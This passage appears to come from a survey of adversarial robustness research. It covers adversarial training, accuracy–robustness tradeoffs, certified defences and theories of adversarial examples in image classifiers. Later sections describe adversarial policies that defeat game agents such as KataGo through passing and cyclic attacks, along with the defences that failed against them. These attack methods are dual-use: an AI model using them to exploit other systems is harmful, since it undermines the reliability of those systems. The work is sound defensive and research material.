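The second column matters to a company choosing a classifier, because the company could use the best ordinary model instead. But it overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures and sometimes far more training data. The first column measures that loss better, though for ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from older training recipes. Newer recipes give better results with the same architecture, so the gap looks smaller than it would be today. The averages also include weak early models, while the most robust CIFAR-10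 model is only about two points below ordinary networks of a similar type.

Training is also slower. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step require about nine times as much computation. Designers often use fewer attack steps for large pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues examined four robust ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step attacks. The classifiers' robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million weights to 62.3% for one with 196.5 million, although differences in training probably account for some of that gap. Adversarial training has also spread to models that combine pictures and language. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it both when a model learns to match pictures with captions and when it learns to follow instructions about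 pictures.

The protection is also narrow, because the network learns to withstand roughly the changes it trained on, and this does not carry over reliably to others. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply at slightly larger budgets. Other kinds of change, such as rotations, altered colours or a few very different pixels, can reduce accuracy even more. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and argues that measuring changes under several norms exposes worst-case failures that would otherwise be missed. Unlike the invalid pictures, this narrow protection is a failure of generalisation, though a designer could also describe it as the result of a threat model that left too much out.

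### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

In 2018 Tsipras and others argued that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in some tasks, however well the classifier is trained. They constructed an artificial task to prove this, and a version with simple numbers shows why the loss occurs.

Every example has the label +1 or −1. One of its input values equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak values each equal 0.05 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak value is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, well below the 0.05 signal. An ordinary classifier would therefore use the weak values and be right nearly every time.

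An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can shift every weak value against the label. This turns an average lean of +0.05 into −0.05, which is exactly what examples with the other label look like. The strong value hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that value is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack must be relying on the weak values, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than 19%, even with more data or a larger network.

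The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that photographs are like the artificial task. In that task, the attack makes the weak values of one class indistinguishable from those of another. People give most photographs the same label before and after a change of 8/255, so the altered picture must still contain enough information to identify the object. A classifier that used this information could be both accurate and robust. The invalid pictures are an exception, so a small conflict between accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable at 8/255.

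Nakkiran suggested that the conflict is between robustness and simplicity. A task can have a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but only if the classifier is complicated enough. That fits the small networks that learned nothing from adversarial training. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give a mathematical version of this reply for tasks with two classes. They compare the boundary that the best robust classifier draws between the classes with the boundary that would give the highest clean accuracy. If the classifier can take any form, and the data meet certain conditions, the distance between the two boundaries is at most

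$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C\varepsilon \;\text{ if the ideal boundary is smooth}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the task. As the budget shrinks, the conflict disappears.

However, the result is of little use for real training sets, because with a limited number of examples the guarantee may require as many as $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$ of them, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, and at a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the number of examples has more than 13,000 digits. The theorem shows that a flexible enough classifier need not give up much accuracy, but it doesn't show that such a classifier can be found.

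Experimental results are more encouraging. Between 2017 and 2024, the best clean accuracy among the CIFAR-10 networks discussed here rose from 87.3% to about 93.7%, while robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to more than 73%. Larger networks and generated training images improved both, so a shortage of data and capacity caused much of the early loss in accuracy. The remaining gap could have the same cause, or it could come partly from a real conflict between clean and robust accuracy, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

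In a 2022 paper cited by Bunzel, Pang and others attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robustness. That definition requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer changes. The paper proposes comparing the network's probabilities for an altered picture with the true probabilities for that altered picture. A perfectly accurate classifier would then also be perfectly robust, which removes the conflict in principle. The new definition would also deal with the horse that has come to look like a deer. But designers don't know the true probabilities for altered pictures, so they have to estimate them with another network, which may be wrong.

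### Defences with a guarantee

Adversarial training makes errors harder to find but can't prove that there are none. A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to thousands of copies of a picture, the network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability $p$ above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is about 0.58. Covering every change that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 picture would take a radius of 1.74. More noise extends the radius only as long as the network can still recognise the pictures,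 and labelling thousands of copies makes every answer slow. Because the program estimates $p$ from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. But a certificate gives a lower limit on robustness that holds even if someone invents a better attack, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit.

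## Why small changes fool image classifiers

The linear argument explains how many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training gives weight to patterns that tiny changes can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns do predict the label, so training a classifier only for accuracy favors using them.

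### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and that $f$ averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

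$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can push the second average below zero. The weak values in the last section's artificial task are examples. Ordinary training lowers the loss with any useful feature, robust or not.

### Training on filtered pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training pictures should give a robust classifier without adversarial training. Nobody can edit them out directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they took an unrelated training picture and altered it until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for both. They then gave the altered picture the first picture's label. Features the robust network doesn't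 use should stay as they were in the unrelated picture, where they don't predict the new label.

They then trained new networks in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures, with budgets measured by the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
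|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training pictures made the network much more robust, so the vulnerability can't come from the training method alone. But the filtered pictures gave far less protection than adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Against attacks of size 3/255, the robust accuracy of the network trained on filtered pictures was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They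 found that the network trained on filtered pictures had gone back to using non-robust features, which the filter had evidently not removed.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a new label and added a small adversarial change, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, that made an ordinary network answer with that label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels. To a person, nearly every picture in this training set looks unaltered and mislabelled.

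When the targets were chosen at random, the new network still labelled 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it labelled 87.9% correctly.

This result is evidence against the idea that adversarial changes exploit only one network's accidental errors. The new network did well on normal photographs, so it must have learned something from the changes that also holds for unaltered pictures. Learning another network's accidental errors would not have helped it classify those photographs.

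One possible loophole is that an attack that pushes a cat towards "dog" might add a faint trace of ordinary, visible dog features, which a network could learn from. Goh's reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that this can account for a little of the accuracy with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that rules it out, in which the target was always the next class in the list. Every cat then had the label "deer", so a network that relied on visible features would call normal cats deer. The new network still labelled 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet.

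Non-robust features also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar features, so a change that reverses a feature in one network reverses it in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the image set that includes the cats labelled "deer". The types that learned better from this set were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by adversarial examples made for the original network.

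### Bugs as well as features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. It succeeded against the first network 98.6% of the time, but the examples made a newly trained network give the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

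Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which every label moves to the next class. A network trained on his examples gave the next class's label to 75.9% of normal test pictures, as one would expect if it had learned only from what people can see. It labelled only 2.5% correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD examples.

He also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every value. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which showed that memorising the wrong labels had caused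 the vulnerability.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept these results. They say they meant that fixing bugs won't be enough while networks also rely on non-robust features, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

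Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the adversarial changes were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it mislabeled, unaltered and with the wrong labels. A new network trained on these pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them.

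Engstrom and colleagues reply that such leakage is what they mean by learning features. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because many frogs appear against green, and a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests a frog. They also point out that Nakkiran's labels came from a trained network too, but a new network learned almost nothing about normal pictures from them. This is a good answer because it shows that wrong labels from a trained network aren't enough, and that the mistakes must also involve patterns that occur in real photographs.

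Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks exploit a bug in one network and how many alter features that other networks also use. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked how much the altered picture changed the copies' predictions. If it changed them less than a tenth as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class would, the attack was probably exploiting a bug. By this measure, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network exploited bugs at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual budget of 8/255. Attacks that exploit bugs seem to need smaller changes, while attacks at the usual budget nearly always alter features that the copies share.

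Bugs are also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped and recoloured adversarial examples, about 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label, compared with only 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. However, the copies have the same design and training pictures, so the measure would count a flaw they all share as a feature of the data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks without labels on pictures filtered for either robust or non-robust features, for example by having the networks fill in hidden parts of a picture. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and compared these methods with ordinary training on labels. On CIFAR-10, pictures filtered for robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy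 of unfiltered ones with every method. For non-robust features, the figure fell as low as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training.

### Textures and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on the training data but isn't what the designers wanted the network to recognise. Some shortcuts are easy to see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers recognise objects by their shape, as people mostly do, or by their surface texture.

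Researchers made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same pictures. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
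| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Classifiers can rely on texture in ImageNet because it is nearly enough to label the pictures correctly. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to almost every distortion they tried, such as noise and changes in contrast, but not to blurring. The network's design therefore didn't force it to rely on texture.

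Texture bias alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, because people can see elephant skin on a cat, while adversarial changes are often too small to notice. The two probably have a common cause, which also makes them resemble reward hacking. Classifiers were trained only to predict correctly, and texture and non-robust features both help them do that. Similarly, the CoastRunners agent was rewarded only for points, and CycleGAN's reconstruction test didn't require the details hidden in its maps to be visible.

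Unlike an agent, which can come across a loophole by trying things out, a classifier doesn't explore. An attacker later searches for inputs that make it fail. A classifier that uses shortcuts also labels most new photographs correctly, whereas the boat never finished the race.

The earlier judgment that adversarial examples are generalisation failures fits Nakkiran's black and white squares, where the network memorised errors. It fits non-robust features less well, because they carry over well to new photographs and fail only when someone deliberately reverses them. The designers wanted a classifier that ignores changes people can't see, but the loss used in ordinary training doesn't include that requirement. To that extent the specification is at fault, and adversarial training corrects it by adding the requirement to the loss.

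### Geometric explanations

Another family of theories holds that because a picture has thousands of input values, any boundary between classes must pass close to most pictures. Ilyas and colleagues object that this can't be the whole explanation, because reasonably robust classifiers exist.

One theory is that a change can be small by the attacker's measure but large compared with the normal variation in the data. Suppose a classifier uses two values from each picture. Value A averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, while value B averages +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. B distinguishes dogs from cats much more reliably. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its average for dogs divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 500. An attacker who lowers B by 0.1 barely changes the picture, but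 moves B by ten standard deviations, from a typical dog's value to a typical cat's.

In this theory, adversarial training makes the classifier treat every value as more variable than it is. For one attack strength, Ilyas and colleagues' formula gives variances of about 1.19 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 0.0001. The weights become about 0.84 and 0.48, so moving B by 0.1 has little effect.

Salvatore and colleagues offered a different geometric explanation in March 2026. They looked at all the pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold for that class. To sample these pictures, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary in:

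$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. The table compares this number for real photographs of a class and for the pictures a network accepts. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions.

| Network | Values per picture | $d$ for photographs | $d$ for accepted pictures |
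|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The set of images that CLIP matches to a caption of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment". If the images a classifier labels "cat" fill nearly all of the space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

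If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds, and a random picture should be further from them. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the ImageNet results showed the same trends. With the most robust networks, static turned into recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes, but with ordinary networks it still looked like static.

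The correlations don't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The searches begin with static, which already varies in almost every direction. If a slight change is enough to make a network confident, nearly all of that variation remains and $d$ is high. The measure may therefore partly reflect how easily small changes fool the network. Training these networks to have a lower dimension would test the explanation better, but nobody had done so.

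*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that small changes fool classifiers because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small. But if an attacker activates 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, the target's activation rises by 1, as if the feature were present. This would explain why adversarial changes look like static.

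In experiments on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet-18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can yet measure its superposition exactly or change it at will.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features from a network, which leaves fewer features to pack in. On an artificial dataset where the robust features were chosen in advance, the network lost exactly the non-robust ones. The two explanations may therefore describe the same failure, one in terms of the data and the other in terms of how a network stores what it learns.

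### Robust classifiers and human vision

If adversarial training removes the features that people can't see, robust classifiers might rely on the same features as people. Tsipras and others found some evidence for this in the gradients, which look more meaningful to people in robust networks than in ordinary ones. The example with values A and B, where the gradient is the list of weights, suggests a possible reason. After ordinary training, the weights point almost at right angles (87°) to the line from the average cat to the average dog. After adversarial training the angle is about 27°, so following the gradient changes a cat into something more like a dog.

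Reznik and colleagues cite further evidence, including a 2020 experiment on small pictures. When robust and ordinary classifiers disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. People may also have some sense of what misleads classifiers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a test in which people guessed the computer's label for adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them, though guessing its label is different from seeing the picture that way.

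Reznik and colleagues set a harder test for four existing robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

When pictures were designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

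The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. Everyone had to side with one of the two classifiers, so the four scores had to average about 50%. However, a classifier that classified the pictures as people do would have scored much higher than the others, and none did.

Results are easier to interpret for classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 such classifiers, all robust. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often. All 17 had adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training made them agree with people more than ordinary networks do.

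These results are compatible with the meaningful gradients. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. It doesn't directly teach the classifier how to separate "lion" from "race car" in pictures further away, although people label those pictures fairly consistently.

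## Opponents trained to defeat game-playing agents

Game-playing agents, like image classifiers, can be misled by faint noise if the attacker can alter what the agent sees, but most attackers can't. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit its camera image, and a trader can place orders on an exchange but can't change anyone else's. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an attacker could make an agent fail simply by playing against it.

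### What counts as an adversarial policy

An adversarial policy, which learns to defeat one fixed victim, has no special powers and makes only moves that the game allows. Because the victim has stopped learning, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Suppose the victim takes action $a_v$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_v(a_v \mid s)$, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted. When the adversary takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

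$$T_{\text{adv}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

Training an adversary against a fixed victim is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. The victim is part of the adversary's environment, so training can find the victim's weaknesses just as it finds bugs in a physics engine.

Some attacks alter what a program observes instead of training an opponent to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) discuss work in which researchers added two stones to the board to make a Go program play badly. They object that an attacker who could choose the program's moves could simply make it resign.

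A policy that beats the victim may simply be a better player, so Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity. In a transitive game, one can rank the players so that each beats everyone below. An adversarial policy breaks this ranking because it beats the victim but loses to amateurs, whom the victim beats. Wang and colleagues also record how much computation the attack takes, since anyone could beat a program by training a copy of it for longer.

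### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to defeat agents that another team had trained by self-play to compete in simulated sports. Each of those agents had practised for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. They got a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

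In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the games with a "masked" runner, which always received the same typical starting position for the blocker instead of the blocker's real position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

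| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but far better against the adversary. The adversary therefore won because of what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way. An ideal reasoner never does worse by having more information, because it can always ignore the extra information.

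To test whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games as blockers and as sumo wrestlers, so being unusual was not enough. As goalkeepers in a penalty shootout, they won 30% to 50% of the time, but a goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker misses.

The attack worked less well in humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. It did even worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this was because the adversary could manipulate fewer of the victim's inputs. The victim observed 15 values for the position of a four-legged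 opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. One retrained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining. But they won by tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least forced them to make contact.

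### Training an opponent for KataGo

The runners were much weaker than a human player, so they might have failed only because they played badly. Wang and colleagues chose a much harder target, KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

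KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of its chance of winning. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations, using the network to choose which to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Each "visit" adds about one position to the tree. Without search, KataGo plays like one of the top 100 players in Europe, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any person.

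The adversary used the same design as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues trained it against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.

They also changed the tree search, which normally assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does. Suppose a trap wins the game if the opponent replies badly and loses it otherwise. A program that would find the good reply itself assumes its opponent will too, so it never sets the trap. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. If the network gives the bad reply a probability of 90%, the search treats the trap as having a 90% chance of winning. The attacker needs to be able to run the network on any position, but doesn't need access to its weights.

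This version of the search does not account for KataGo's own lookahead. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes. Wang and colleagues used the faster version for most of their results.

A new network that plays random moves would lose every game against KataGo and learn little from the results. The researchers therefore trained the adversary on a curriculum of snapshots that KataGo's developers had published from its whole training history. The adversary first played an early, weaker snapshot. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later snapshot, and eventually to the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

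### The passing trick

The first successful adversary took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that these stones were lost and remove them at the end of the game. The rules KataGo trained with have no such step. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo passed without capturing the scattered stones. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the empty parts of its area.

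This adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins were more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under exactly these rules and could have captured the stones before passing.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing when that could change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule barely weakened KataGo, which still won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version.

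### The cyclic attack

Another adversary, trained against KataGo with the fix, found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring, or cycle, of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which an amateur would do easily. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring.

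| KataGo's search per move | Passing fix | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from 50 games, so the true rate could easily be between about 58% and 84%. Still, ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

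Search helps so little because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often changed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A deeper search detects the capture slightly earlier, but usually too late to prevent it.

The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. In a later paper, some of the same researchers put the figure at 10%.

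Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low figures understate how widespread the weakness is, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played other programs. People can use the attack without this limitation. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

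### Three attempts at a defence

The attack is easy to explain to a beginner, which suggests that a superhuman program should be able to learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to achieve this.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the simplest defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training.

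The researchers built their own defence by training a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, so the researchers trained new ones to test it.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program from scratch using a different type of network, a vision transformer. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which then fails for a large ring. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

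All three defences failed against new adversaries. The last column gives the computation used to train each attacker, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the defender.

| Defence | Defender's visits | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
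| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading, because the transformer had trained only briefly and its attacker's training started from the original adversary. The extra training took less computation than training the transformer. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits.

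In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The low-compute attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. But the defender had become a weaker player. At 4,096 visits each, the KataGo network it started from beat it in 66% of games. Image classifiers trained against attacks similarly lose accuracy on unaltered images.

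Most of the new attacks varied the size of the ring or the group inside it. A person hardly notices the differences and can defend against all of these attacks in the same way. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead of learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, but that finding enough attacks to train on is difficult. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

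Searching for difficult starting positions may reveal weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a program that does this for agents in a football simulator. The program divides the pitch into 160 squares and, for each position of the ball, looks for situations in which a strong agent does much worse than some other known policy would, which shows that the agent could have avoided the failure.

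Since a different type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. An agent that only meets an opponent of its own strength, with its own way of judging positions, may never explore the situations that would expose its errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. All the programs known to be vulnerable learned in much the same way, and nobody has compared them with an equally strong program that learned differently. Lack of experience also can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had practised on many rings and still misjudged new ones. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer would not have it.

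### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new network as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement doesn't mention cyclic attacks, and nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against them. The earlier transformer failed against these attacks, so the new networks may also be vulnerable.

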